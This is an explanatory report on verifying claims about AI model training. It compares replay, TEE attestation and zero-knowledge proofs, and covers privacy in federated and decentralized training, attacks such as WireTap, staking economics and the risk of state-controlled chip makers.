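| Document review | Whether the declared figures agree with invoices, power use and each other | The company wrote most of the documents | Only the regulator's conclusion |
| Replay on the regulator's machines | Whether sampled steps lead to the committed checkpoints | Misses rare false steps and undeclared runs | Only the regulator's conclusion |
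| Attestation | Which program ran and, if the program records them, its data and weights | The company may have physical access to the servers | The signed report, for anyone who trusts the chip maker and the site |
| Proof of training | Whether the proved steps followed the committed procedure | Misses undeclared runs, and no system is ready at this scale | The proof itself |

For a compute claim under the AI Act, document review should come first, because it takes little effort and the Commission can punish false answers. Replay is the natural next check. In the $100 million run that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use as their example, replaying 300 of 100,000 steps would cost about $300,000 in computation. Proving the same steps would cost many times more. The 11 replays that were enough in the €30 million example would cost about $11,000.

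The examiners should run the replay on machines that the company does not control, because otherwise the company could return the expected hashes without doing the computation. They also need old checkpoints and batches. The European Commission lists weights and source code among the things it may access, but not training data or checkpoints, so it might have to request those as additional information. By then the company may have deleted them, since the power to order a company to keep its data covers AI systems rather than models. The articles on notification and evaluation also do not require developers to publish hashes during training. Such a requirement would take little effort to meet and would stop a company from inventing a training history after an inquiry starts.

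Attestation is most useful to a regulator when the developer rents its cluster, because the signed reports and the invoices then both depend on a company with less reason to lie than the developer has. Even then, *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for large-scale frontier training.

### Whether the public can rely on the regulator

With the first two checks, the public has to trust the Commission's competence and honesty instead of the company's. The Commission's rules offer some reassurance. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months, and the experts must declare their interests.

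A finding of guilt gets much more scrutiny than a finding of innocence. If the Commission plans to fine a company, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file, and the company can challenge the fine in court. If the Commission closes the case, nobody with an interest in proving it wrong has the same access. A business customer whose complaint started the case may comment before the decision, but a member of the public may never learn what the examiners looked at.

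A zero-knowledge proof would let anyone check, without seeing the model, that a declared run stayed under $10^{25}$ operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name this as the immediate use for their design. Until such a system exists, the Commission could publish the company's commitments, the randomly chosen steps and the result of each replay. The public couldn't rerun those steps, but a court or a second team of examiners could later repeat the same checks on the same files.

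## Who must not see the weights and the data

The European Commission can demand a model's weights, but most verifiers cannot. Developers have good reason to refuse to share them, because anyone who copies the weights has the product. Hospitals that supply patient records may have no right to show them to outsiders. The company that rents out the servers has the best opportunity to copy both the weights and the records, even though it isn't checking anything.

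The two tools hide the weights and the data from different parties, though people often call both privacy-preserving. The verifier of a zero-knowledge proof learns only that the claim is true, but the machine that computes the proof has to read the weights and the data. A TEE should also hide them from the machine's operator.

### Four secrets and five parties

Suppose a trainer rents servers from an operator, trains on a data owner's records and makes a claim to a verifier. The trainer computes any proof on the rented servers. The table shows which tool keeps each secret from each party, provided that nobody breaks the TEE. "Both" means that either tool is enough on its own.

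| Secret | Machine operator | Trainer | Data owner | Verifier | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | TEE | TEE, in the rare case that even the trainer must not hold them | Both | Both | Both, until the trainer publishes them |
| Training data | TEE | TEE | Both, for other owners' data | Both | Both during the check; neither for what the finished model reveals |
| Architecture and recipe | TEE, if they arrive as encrypted data | Neither: the trainer wrote them | Both, in part | Both, in part | Both, in part |
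| Verifier's tests | TEE | TEE | Both | Neither: the verifier wrote them | Both |

An auditor that wants to hide its tests from the trainer needs a TEE. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer eventually sees the test texts and can tune its next model to them, so the auditor needs new texts every time. With a TEE, the auditor could send encrypted tests to an attested program that runs the committed model and returns only a score.

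ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), has a similar limit. The provider commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any function of the two. The provider has to compute the function, so it learns what the auditor is looking for. The answers can also reveal secrets, even when the proofs don't. For example, an auditor with unlimited queries can check whether particular records are in the dataset and slowly compile a list of them.

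The architecture is harder to hide than the weights. Liang and colleagues' scheme hides the weights and training data from the auditor but makes the architecture public. With a TEE, someone has to read the measured program to know what program its hash identifies, and that person learns the recipe if it is written into the program.

A finished model can leak its training data. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) reviews studies in which users reconstructed entire training examples from a model. Neither trusted hardware nor cryptographic proofs prevent this, because a model can memorise a patient's record even when it is trained honestly.

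### Proving on someone else's machine

Proving even one training step of a frontier model would take so many GPUs that a trainer might want to pay someone else to do it.

Outsourcing the proving doesn't weaken soundness, but it can expose private data. *Prezta* (2026), a system for proving that a user has permission to access something, lets weak devices such as phones hand the proving to a cloud service. An attacker who took over the service still couldn't forge a permission, and could at worst obtain a log of attempted accesses. If the service were proving a training claim, the attacker could obtain the whole dataset and every version of the weights.

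*SNARKChain* (2025), a design for a marketplace where strangers compute proofs for pay, lists three ways to keep the inputs from them:

- **Secure multi-party computation (MPC):** The client splits each secret into random-looking shares and gives them to different workers, who compute the proof together.
- **Fully homomorphic encryption:** The worker computes on encrypted inputs without decrypting them.
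- **Blinding:** The client masks each private input with a random value, and the worker computes the proof from the masked inputs.

SNARKChain's designers prefer blinding for their marketplace, partly because it doesn't require the client and the worker to keep exchanging messages. Homomorphic encryption is far from ready for this use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged it too immature even for running a large model, which takes far less computation than proving its training.

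MPC is easiest to see with two servers. To share a weight $a$, the client picks a random number $a_1$, sends it to one server and sends $a_2 = a - a_1$ to the other, working modulo a large prime. Each share alone looks random. To add two shared numbers, each server adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder:

$$ab = a_1b_1 + a_1b_2 + a_2b_1 + a_2b_2$$

The two middle terms combine shares from different servers, so the servers must exchange masked messages to compute them. Training consists mostly of multiplications, so this communication soon takes up most of the running time. The secrecy also disappears if the servers pool their shares, so renting both from the same cloud company protects very little.

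Prezta's designers suggest using such a committee of servers for full privacy. Cryptographers are also looking for ways to do without the committee. *PCC* (2026), a paper on anonymous credentials, cites a 2026 method for private outsourcing to a single server.

A trainer can also run the prover inside a TEE on the rented machine. Anyone who breaks that TEE gets the weights and the data but still can't prove a false claim. With attestation alone, the same break might expose the weights and the data and let the attacker forge the evidence.

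None of this matters much to a developer that owns its data centre, because it is both trainer and operator, and computing a proof there exposes the weights and data to nobody new. Attestation is also weakest in this setting.

### Keeping weights secret on a rented server

Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic consider a model owner, a user and a cloud provider who don't trust each other. Their design covers running a finished model, but most of it would carry over to training:

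1. The owner encrypts the weights and stores them with the cloud provider.
2. A program starts inside a TEE and generates a temporary key pair. The attestation includes the public key.
3. A key management service, which holds the key to the weights, checks the attestation. It encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
4. Only the program inside the TEE can decrypt that message, and with it the weights.

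The program is a generic loader and contains no secrets, because the architecture arrives with the weights as encrypted data. All three parties can therefore read the source code and build the program themselves to check the published version.

A generic loader also lets a verifier inspect the program without learning the recipe. But if the loader accepts any encrypted recipe, a valid attestation would give the verifier almost no information about the training procedure. To support a training claim, the loader would also have to check the recipe against the claim, for example by counting operations, and include the result in its signed report.

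The location of the key service matters as much as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the service runs in the owner's cloud account, an attacker who takes over the administrator's login can find the encrypted weights and grant themselves permission to decrypt them. Running the service on the owner's machines avoids this but is difficult to engineer. Running it inside the TEE is harder still, but RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require it. The service must also stop accepting retired versions of the program, or an attacker can start an old one with a known flaw and have it decrypt the weights.

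Unlike inference, a long training run keeps writing checkpoints to disk, and the program has to encrypt each one before it leaves the TEE. The owner of a very dangerous model might not want any of its own staff to hold the weights. It could train the model inside a TEE that passes the finished model straight to the system that runs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention this option but leave its design to others.

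### Four hospitals, one model

Suppose four hospitals want to train a diagnostic model together without showing one another their patients' records. They could send encrypted records to one TEE in the cloud. This is simple, but one successful attack on that machine would expose the records from all four hospitals.

The usual alternative is federated learning. A central model provider sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own records and sends back an update. The provider averages the updates and starts another round. The records never leave the hospital that holds them, so each hospital is its own machine operator.

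The harder problem is then making sure everyone follows the procedure. One hospital might skip the step that removes patients' names, or train on only half its records to save money. The provider might leave out one hospital's updates. Nobody can check by looking at the records, because the arrangement was meant to keep them private.

Ordinary TEE systems often depend on secrecy even when the goal is only correct execution. For example, an attacker who reads the key for an attested connection can send false updates that appear to come from the TEE. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024; since revised) addresses this with isolated environments called exclaves, which protect a computation from interference but hold no secrets in software. An attacker who reads everything in an exclave therefore finds no key for sending false updates.

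The evidence is a set of signed records, one for each operation in each round. Each record contains hashes of the inputs, code and outputs. The exclave requests the signature from a separate security processor, which prevents all other software from accessing the signing key. The hospital or provider adds its own signature, so an auditor who finds a false record can tell who is responsible.

The auditor joins the records into a graph by matching each output hash to the next input hash:

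- If someone changed an update in transit, the hashes don't match and the graph has a gap.
- If a hospital changed the training code, the code hash isn't on the approved list.
- If a hospital skipped the removal of names, the dataset that entered training doesn't match any output of the approved cleaning program.
- If the provider dropped a hospital's update, the graph has the wrong shape.

The auditor sees only hashes throughout.

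Guo and colleagues tested the system with four participants on AMD processors, some with NVIDIA H100s:

| Model | Slowdown compared with no protection |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (137 million parameters) | Under 10% |
| BERT (110 million) | 9% |
| VGG9, an image classifier | 9% |
| LeNet, a very small image classifier | 29% |

LeNet does so little training per round that fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. Creating and signing a record took about 3 milliseconds, while hashing a gigabyte of input took 686 milliseconds. Checking the dataset's integrity cut disk read speed by 62%, although this hardly matters when training takes most of the time.

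The prototype falls short of the design. AMD doesn't let outsiders change the security processor's firmware, so Guo and colleagues used a software module inside the virtual machine instead. That module holds a signing key in the virtual machine's memory, which an exclave should avoid. The processors were also from the Milan generation, whose root secret Shen and Qin later extracted, so an attacker could forge the signatures no matter how few secrets the exclave holds.

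Exclaves don't hide the model from the hospitals either. Each hospital's administrator could copy the weights from memory during training. To prevent that, the model provider has to rely on the TEE's secrecy after all.

The hospitals could use zero-knowledge proofs instead. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) proves both the local training and the central averaging without revealing the datasets or the intermediate local models. Anyone can check the final proof, but a trusted auditor has to vouch that the input data is authentic. The proving machine sees everything, which does no harm here because each hospital can compute the proof about its own records. Proving one round for LeNet takes roughly 150 seconds and yields a 70-kilobyte proof. LeNet is tiny, so hospitals with a larger model would probably have to use something like exclaves for now.

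### Certifying that a model protects its training data

None of the above stops the finished model from revealing a patient's record. Differential privacy limits this by adding noise during training. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one person's record. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

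With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the model would look almost the same without one person's data. At each step, the training program limits the length of each record's gradient to $C$, averages the gradients and adds random noise.

Noise makes models worse, so a company has a motive to promise it and leave it out. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (September 2026), an image classifier reached 92% accuracy without differential privacy and 53% with $\varepsilon = 2$.

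The design targets older GPUs that have no TEE. The GPU stores the data and computes the gradients, while a TEE on the CPU keeps the trusted copy of the model and generates the noise. After the GPU commits to its result for a step, the TEE decides at random whether to recompute it. The TEE releases the seed for that step's noise only after that, so the GPU can't choose a gradient that cancels the noise.

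With checks on 10% of steps, training language models took 4.4–14.9% longer than private training on the GPU alone. Running everything inside the CPU's TEE would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. If the company cheats outright on 50 steps, the TEE catches it with probability $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. The image classifier's checks added about 20 times as much overhead as the language models', so the TEE checked only 2% or 5% of its steps in the experiments. At 2%, a company that cheats on 50 steps goes undetected 36% of the time.

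The harm from 50 false steps depends on the company's goal. Using them to improve accuracy gained less than one percentage point on every task except one, where the gain was about 2.3. Standard tests found no measurable extra leakage about who was in the data. But a trainer who used every false step to expose one person could do far more damage. With $M$ false steps out of $T$ and $N$ records, the worst case multiplies $\varepsilon$ by approximately $2N\sqrt{M/T}$. For 50,000 records and 1% of the steps, the factor is 10,000, which leaves no meaningful protection. A company that already holds the records has little reason to do this, but the certificate doesn't rule it out.

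This certificate protects patients from people who use the model but not from the company that trains it, because the data sits on an ordinary GPU. Unlike an exclave, the TEE here must also keep secrets: the future noise, and each decision to check until the GPU has committed. The analysis leaves out timing and other side channels that might reveal a decision early.

### What still leaks

A side channel is any indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing, its use of shared caches or patterns in encrypted memory. Guo and colleagues cite a long series of attacks that read secrets from TEEs through side channels. On GPUs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list performance counters and debugging features as risks. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail can expose secrets too.

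A government might be able to defeat a TEE without anyone touching the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* discusses national security letters, US demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. A cloud provider under such an order could capture the traffic around a TEE, and a chip maker might have to hand over keys. The traffic and the keys together could be enough to defeat the TEE. The essay describes the handover of keys as speculative, because it assumes that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell.

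Proofs leak less information, but still some. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the public chain of hashes reveals how many layers the model has, and the amount of storage suggests its approximate size. They reply that developers already disclose both under the rules the design would serve. A rival can also learn something about the budget from any public limit on total computation.

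The network tap is a bigger worry, because servers that share a training run often send pieces of the weights to each other. A verifier's tap would read those pieces before hashing them, so the secrecy of the weights would depend on a device the trainer doesn't own. The trainer would need to inspect the tap and make sure only hashes leave it.

It helps when designers list what their system leaks. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for proving that a commercial language model produced a given answer, explicitly lists what it reveals, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of the output, upper bounds on the model's size, and the model version behind each request. Customers of such services can already see much of this. A developer could ask for a similar list before agreeing to a proof of training.

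### More operators, less secrecy

A verifier who distrusts one operator might have five independent operators run the same computation, then compare the results. The essay on permissionless TEEs explains that this helps integrity, because one honest operator who gets a different result is enough to reveal a problem. But it weakens secrecy, because the weights could leak from any operator that holds them.

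Suppose an attacker has an independent chance $q$ of compromising each of $n$ operators:

$$P(\text{undetected false result}) = q^n, \qquad P(\text{leak}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ = 5%, a single operator gives a 5% chance of an undetected false result and a 5% chance of a leak. With five operators, the chance of an undetected false result falls to about 3 in 10 million, but the chance of a leak rises to 23%. Spreading the operators over several countries doesn't help prevent a leak if each holds a full copy, because an order from one government is enough to cause one.

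MPC can fix this. If each of the five operators holds only one share and the attacker needs all five, the chance of a leak also falls to about 3 in 10 million. However, MPC slows computation and requires much more network traffic, and this overhead gets worse the further apart the operators are. MPC also helps less if all five use the same chip, since one flaw could then expose every share.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can add verifiers without adding places where the secrets might leak. A thousand regulators can check the same proof while only the prover has the weights. If they each replayed part of the run instead, every one of them would need the weights or a TEE that holds them.

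## Paying strangers to train: decentralized networks

Some developers train a model without owning or renting a cluster. They offer to pay anyone on the internet who will do part of the training on their own GPUs, and a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, records contributions and rewards. Unlike the hospitals training a model together, who knew one another, the operators of these GPUs may be anonymous, and nobody else can inspect their machines.

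Decentralized networks that pay strangers to train are close to the worst case for trusted hardware. Operators gain by skipping work, since GPU time is expensive, and they have unlimited physical access to the hardware meant to prevent cheating. Lee, António and Khan (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, also warned that participants might steal models or leak data without fearing legal consequences or damage to their reputation. Unlike a regulator, which can fine a company, a network that catches an anonymous cheat can only stop paying that account, and the owner can open another.

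With each update, an operator claims to have trained honestly on the data the network assigned. The network has to check these claims cheaply, or it loses the savings that made strangers' machines attractive.

### How three training runs checked contributions

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was, in March 2026, the largest training run of this kind. The 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly web text, using roughly $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a twentieth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%.

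The participants, or peers, were hardly hobbyists, since each needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. In each round, a peer trained its own copy of the model for 20 minutes and then uploaded a heavily compressed record of how far its weights had moved, $\hat\Delta_r$. The network averaged the updates from $R$ selected peers and applied the result to the shared weights $\theta$:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \hat\Delta_r^{(t)}$$

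Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. On average, 24 peers submitted updates and 17 of these counted. At least 70 accounts contributed over the run, but accounts can change hands, so the number of people may have been higher.

Two other runs controlled who could take part. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and at most 14 machines, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, accepted only whitelisted participants. Covenant-72B had no whitelist and relied on a scoring system called Gauntlet:

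1. A validator checks basic facts about every peer, such as whether it is online and whether its copy of the model is in step with the others.
2. For a sample of peers, it measures the model's error on a little text before and after applying the peer's update.
3. It compares the improvement on the peer's assigned data with the improvement on other data. A peer whose update helps more with the other data gets a negative score, which discourages copying someone else's work.
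4. It keeps a running ranking, selects the best peers for the round and rescales their updates, so that nobody can dominate the average by sending a huge one.

Gauntlet takes little computation because the validator runs the model on a few batches instead of repeating the training. But it measures whether an update is useful, not how the peer produced it, so a peer could mix pirated books into its assigned data and still score well. The scores are reasonable evidence that peers did useful work, but poor evidence that they trained only on the dataset. They also don't cover the chat version of the model, which Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned outside the network on another 14.8 billion tokens.

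### WireTap

Attestation could in principle fill this gap if the network admitted only machines with a valid report from an approved training program. Several blockchain networks used attestation to admit machines for other kinds of work until researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed the WireTap attack on 30 September 2025.

According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, researchers with physical access to an Intel server extracted its attestation key within 45 minutes, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists four networks against which they demonstrated the attack: Secret, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE. Secret and Phala run programs on confidential data, and the researchers could decrypt that data throughout each network. On Crust, which pays operators to store files, they could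 fake the proofs of storage. They also joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received a secret that the network is meant to give only to trusted machines.

The researchers advised networks to require some further permission before letting anyone join as a trusted node, which a network can't do and stay fully open. Newer servers are also vulnerable, since TEE.fail extended the attack to them a month later.

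### What one stolen key can do

A regulator inspecting a company can ask for a list of the company's servers, and a forged report has to match one of them. An open network has no such list, so if attestation is the only requirement for joining, anyone with one extracted key can sign reports for any number of machines that don't exist.

An attacker can use fake machines to collect rewards for work that was never done, and also to vote on results. Suppose a network with 20 honest machines picks five machines at random to check each result and accepts the majority's verdict. An attacker who adds 10 fake machines controls the majority in 19% of checks. An attacker who adds 40 controls it in 80%.

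A network can make this harder by admitting each processor only once, using the processor identifier in Intel's reports. The attacker then needs another processor for every false machine, but the rule also shuts out honest operators who run several virtual machines on one processor. The rule doesn't protect secrecy, because one false machine is enough to obtain a secret that all trusted machines share. Covenant-72B largely avoided the secrecy problem by training on public web text and publishing its weights.

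### Signed statements of custody

According to the essay on permissionless TEEs, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had controls beyond attestation or added them. None said it would stay open to anyone with a valid attestation report.

A compromise is to admit any machine for which a trusted company signs a statement of custody. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, draft of July 2026) sets out the contents of Intel's format for this, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. The statement links a machine's identifier to the name of an owner. A verifier checks the signature and confirms that the identifier matches the one in the machine's attestation. A cloud company, a fleet manager or the platform's owner signs the statement, rather than Intel. Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking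 these statements.

Anyone can use the tools to sign a statement about a server in their own basement, so the draft leaves the network to decide whose signatures it accepts. The statement also contains only the owner's name, so the network has to find out elsewhere whether the owner physically protects its machines.

The draft also has no built-in way to revoke an individual endorsement, and Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. An owner who suspects that a key was stolen can reset the machine, which gives it a new identifier. But the thief could apparently keep presenting forged reports with the old identifier and endorsement, unless the network requires recent endorsements or the signer revokes the certificate behind the old one. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods and suggest separate certificates for small groups of machines, so that revoking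 one doesn't affect every machine.

| Admission rule | Who can join | What the network gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid attestation | Anyone with a suitable server | Protection against operators who attack their own machines |
| Endorsement from an approved hosting company | Anyone who hosts with a company on the list | Machines at home, and independence from whoever keeps the list |
| Endorsement from one cloud company | That company's customers | Independence from that company |
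| Individual approval | People the network has vetted | Anonymous participation |

Secret Network combines two of these rules. Machines on Microsoft Azure can join without manual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are, while other machines need a whitelist entry or a vote.

*Proof of Cloud* treats the data centre as a disinterested third party, which seems fair here, since a large hosting company has little reason to care which of two anonymous peers gets paid. The loss of openness may also be smaller for training than for other blockchain work, because people with eight B200s probably keep them in a data centre already. But if everyone rents from the same company, the network depends on that company even though anyone can join.

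Chips that protect their keys even from their owners would make custody statements unnecessary. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open hardware of this kind, but the research programme for its signing chip alone is due to last four years.

### Repeating the work when someone objects

A network can also check training without trusted hardware by repeating some of the work. Suppose two operators run the same million training steps from the same starting weights and get different results. A referee asks both for the hash of their weights after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the disagreement began after that step. Otherwise, it began at or before it. The referee halves the range about 20 times to find the first step on which they differ, then repeats only that step. Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, settles disputes in roughly this way.

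The referee does very little work, and only one of the two operators has to be honest. But somebody has to pay for the second run. Honest machines must also produce identical bits, or rounding differences will look like cheating, which is a problem when strangers use whatever GPUs they have.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that tolerates different GPUs and repeats only a sample of the work. It is designed for a customer who pays one untrusted provider to fine-tune a model. The provider saves checkpoints at regular intervals, posts a commitment to them on a blockchain, and only then learns which intervals a committee will replay.

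After each replay, the committee computes the gradient at its own final weights and at the provider's, using the same batch, and takes the difference for each parameter. It then compares many percentiles of these differences with limits measured beforehand on honest runs across ten types of GPU. Using many percentiles makes it much harder to hide a large change to a few parameters than using a single average would.

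The tests covered a language model with 4 billion parameters, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. Su and colleagues tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals in four ways: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision, and slightly altering the data. The check rejected every tampered interval and accepted all the others.

They also tried an attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them while pushing the model towards chosen wrong answers. This attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions in the language model without the check and none with it. An older method that compares the distance between final weights failed completely on the same model when the intervals were 2,000 steps long.

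These results apply to the intervals the committee opens. If it opens 5% of all intervals, a single false one has a 95% chance of going unexamined. In the overhead experiments, the provider trained only about 25 million of the language model's parameters. In that setup, replaying 5% of the intervals with a five-member committee added 14.3% to the computation, and keeping checkpoints only every 2,000 steps cut storage from 91 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes.

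The scheme needs public data and an honest majority on the committee. A network that picks committee members by counting attested machines would therefore be vulnerable to fake machines again. Using the scheme for a run like Covenant-72B would take extra work, because each peer keeps its own optimizer state and a record of the changes that compression left out of earlier updates. A replay won't match unless the peer commits to both and hands them over.

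### How large a stake has to be

An anonymous operator has little reason to act honestly unless failing one of these checks costs money. Networks therefore ask operators to deposit a stake, which they lose if they fail a check.

Let $R$ be the reward, $S$ the stake, $C$ the cost of honest work, $c$ the part of that cost that cheating saves, and $q$ the chance of a check. Assume that a check always exposes cheating. An honest operator earns $R - C$. A cheat keeps the reward with probability $1-q$, loses the stake with probability $q$ and spends only $C - c$, so on average it earns

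$$(1-q)R - qS - (C - c)$$

Honest work pays better if

$$q(S+R) > c$$

With $q$ = 5%, $R$ = 10 and $c$ = 8, the stake has to exceed $8/0.05 - 10 = 150$, fifteen times the reward.

| Chance of a check | Stake needed (reward 10, saving 8) |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 150 |
| 10% | More than 70 |
| 25% | More than 22 |
| 80% | Almost none |

A large stake also makes the network less open, because honest operators without savings can't join. The network can lower the stake by checking more often, but then it pays for more replays.

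The example assumes the network checks either the whole job or none of it. Checking random intervals deters lazy operators much better. Suppose the job has 500 intervals, faking all of them saves 8, and the network checks a random 5%. An operator who fakes one interval saves only 0.016 and has a 5% chance of losing a reward of 10, which is enough to deter that. An operator who fakes 100 saves 1.6 but gets caught more than 99% of the time.

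Su and colleagues still calculate large deposits. For a fine-tuning job priced on a single gaming GPU, the deposit is $493 if 5% of intervals are audited and $2,436 if 1% are. These figures seem to assume that the chance of detection is no higher than the share of intervals audited. That is accurate for a provider that cheats in only one interval, but such a provider saves very little work, so the deposits look larger than needed to deter providers from skipping work.

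### Attackers who don't mind losing the stake

A saboteur may want only one false interval, and the saved electricity is beside the point. Su and colleagues allow for this with a term $V$, the private value of getting away with the deviation. They also include $\eta$, the chance that a check wrongly punishes an honest operator. In the notation above, their condition is

$$(q-\eta)(S+R) > c + (1-q)V$$

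With $\eta$ = 0.5% and no private value, the stake in the example rises from 150 to about 168. If corrupting the model is worth 1,000 to the attacker, the stake has to exceed 21,000. For a government or a competitor, $V$ could far exceed any deposit that honest operators could afford, so a stake would mostly add to the price of an attack rather than deter it. The people setting the stake also won't know $V$.

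Scoring updates by their usefulness probably doesn't help much either. In one of Su and colleagues' experiments, an attacker made an image classifier give chosen wrong answers on ten selected pictures. All ten attacks worked, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. A validator that measures average error on a few batches would be unlikely to detect such a small change. Covenant-72B's rescaling limits one peer's share of the average update to about 6% in a round with 17 contributors, but an attacker can contribute to many rounds or through several accounts.

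Random checks can still detect sabotage, even if they don't deter it. If the network replays each update with a probability of 5%, ten corrupted updates all escape detection 60% of the time, and a hundred all escape 0.6% of the time. Taking away the attacker's stake doesn't undo the damage. Every later update builds on the corrupted weights, so the network must return to a checkpoint from before the attacker's first contribution and repeat the training since then. Replaying every update before averaging it would avoid this, but the other peers would wait about 20 more minutes per round, and the network would need as many GPUs for checking as for training.

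### Full proofs

A cryptographic proof of every update would deal with both lazy operators and saboteurs. The network could reject a false update immediately, whoever sent it, rather than rely on a stake to discourage it. It also wouldn't need the network tap in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, because it pays for a particular update, and what else the operator's machine was doing doesn't matter.

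The obstacle is that proofs are slow and expensive to generate. In 2024, Lee and colleagues rejected them even for running a model, because the leading system took 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving has become faster since then, but training is harder to prove than a forward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a full training step costs $14,000 in a run where the step itself costs about $1,000. If that ratio held in an open network, proving every step would make training about 15 times as expensive. Proving a random 5% of steps would add about 70%, compared with OVIG's 14.3%, but would remove the need for an honest committee.

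It is hard to say how much checking these networks can afford. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that the industry has concentrated on showing that decentralized training is possible and has not yet rigorously compared its cost with that of ordinary data centres. If strangers' GPUs turn out to be only slightly cheaper, even a 14% overhead from checking could use up the saving.

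## States that make or alter their own AI chips

A network that pays anonymous operators can treat Intel, AMD and NVIDIA as neutral, because a chip maker has no stake in which of them gets paid. When one state checks another, the chip maker often comes from one of the two and so may not be neutral. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that today's TEEs are secure only if the manufacturer is honest and nobody with physical access attacks them. Guards and seals at a data centre don't protect against a dishonest manufacturer.

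### What a manufacturer can do that a technician can't

A state that designs a chip or runs the factory can give every chip the same hidden weakness before an inspector sees any of them. Checking the chips for tampering won't reveal it, because nobody has altered them since they left the factory. A technician, by contrast, attacks machines one at a time and may leave traces.

A state may be able to forge a chip's report without altering any chips. If it owns the manufacturer or can give it secret orders, it can have the manufacturer use its root key to certify a signing key generated on a laptop. The state can then use that key to sign a report naming any program, dataset and model, and every signature will be valid even though no chip produced the report.

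A secret order for a manufacturer's certifying key is more plausible than one for the keys inside existing chips, since outsiders don't know whether Intel and AMD keep copies of those. A manufacturer needs its certifying key for as long as it ships new chips, so a government can demand it at any point during that time.

The verifier can record every chip's public key at a joint inspection and later reject any key not recorded then. That stops newly invented keys, but the manufacturer may have kept copies of the matching private keys. To rule this out, each chip has to generate its own private key where nobody can copy it, and the verifier has to confirm that the design works this way.

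### False reports and foreign chips

If a developer avoids its own country's chips to make its attestations more credible, the foreign chips it uses instead might leak its secrets, corrupt its training or stop working on command.

| Developer and chips | Value of the attestation to the rival state | Risk to the developer from the chips' maker |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer, Huawei chips | Almost none to the US, because China could control the keys | Low |
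| Chinese developer, NVIDIA chips | Some to the US, if someone independent guards the site | Leaks, sabotage or a remote shutdown |
| US developer, NVIDIA chips | Almost none to China, because the US could control the keys | Low |
| Either developer, chips from a third country | Some, if the rival trusts that country | Depends on relations with that country |

A manufacturer can also understate how fast its chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an obstacle to accounting for computation. If the chips run at twice their declared speed, a verifier who counts chip-hours will mistake a run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations for one of $10^{25}$. The verifier can get a rough estimate of their speed by comparing them with familiar chips, but a precise one requires examining the circuits and measuring the clock speed.

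AI chips are harder to count when a country makes its own. The seller's records put a rough limit on how many chips an importing country has, but the best records of domestically made chips belong to the country's own factories.

### Huawei and official suspicion

Huawei designs its own AI chips, the Ascend series, and China has factories that can make them. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* listed Huawei among companies that had implemented or announced a form of confidential computing for AI chips. Huawei's He Tingbo has since spoken at ISCAS, a circuits conference, and presented a plan for further chip development, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Issue 5 2026*.

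The threat to attestation already exists. A state with the certifying key can sign a false report about training done on any hardware, so the threat doesn't depend on whether Huawei's chips match NVIDIA's or how many Huawei can make. The number and speed of the chips matter much more for undeclared compute.

The US government was concerned about tampered chips before the current AI chips existed. The Department of Defense first publicly discussed hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a chip's circuits) in 2005, according to *Red Team vs. Blue Team* by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. The department also runs a Trusted Foundry Program, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions as a possible way to get chips from a designer and factory that the verifier trusts.

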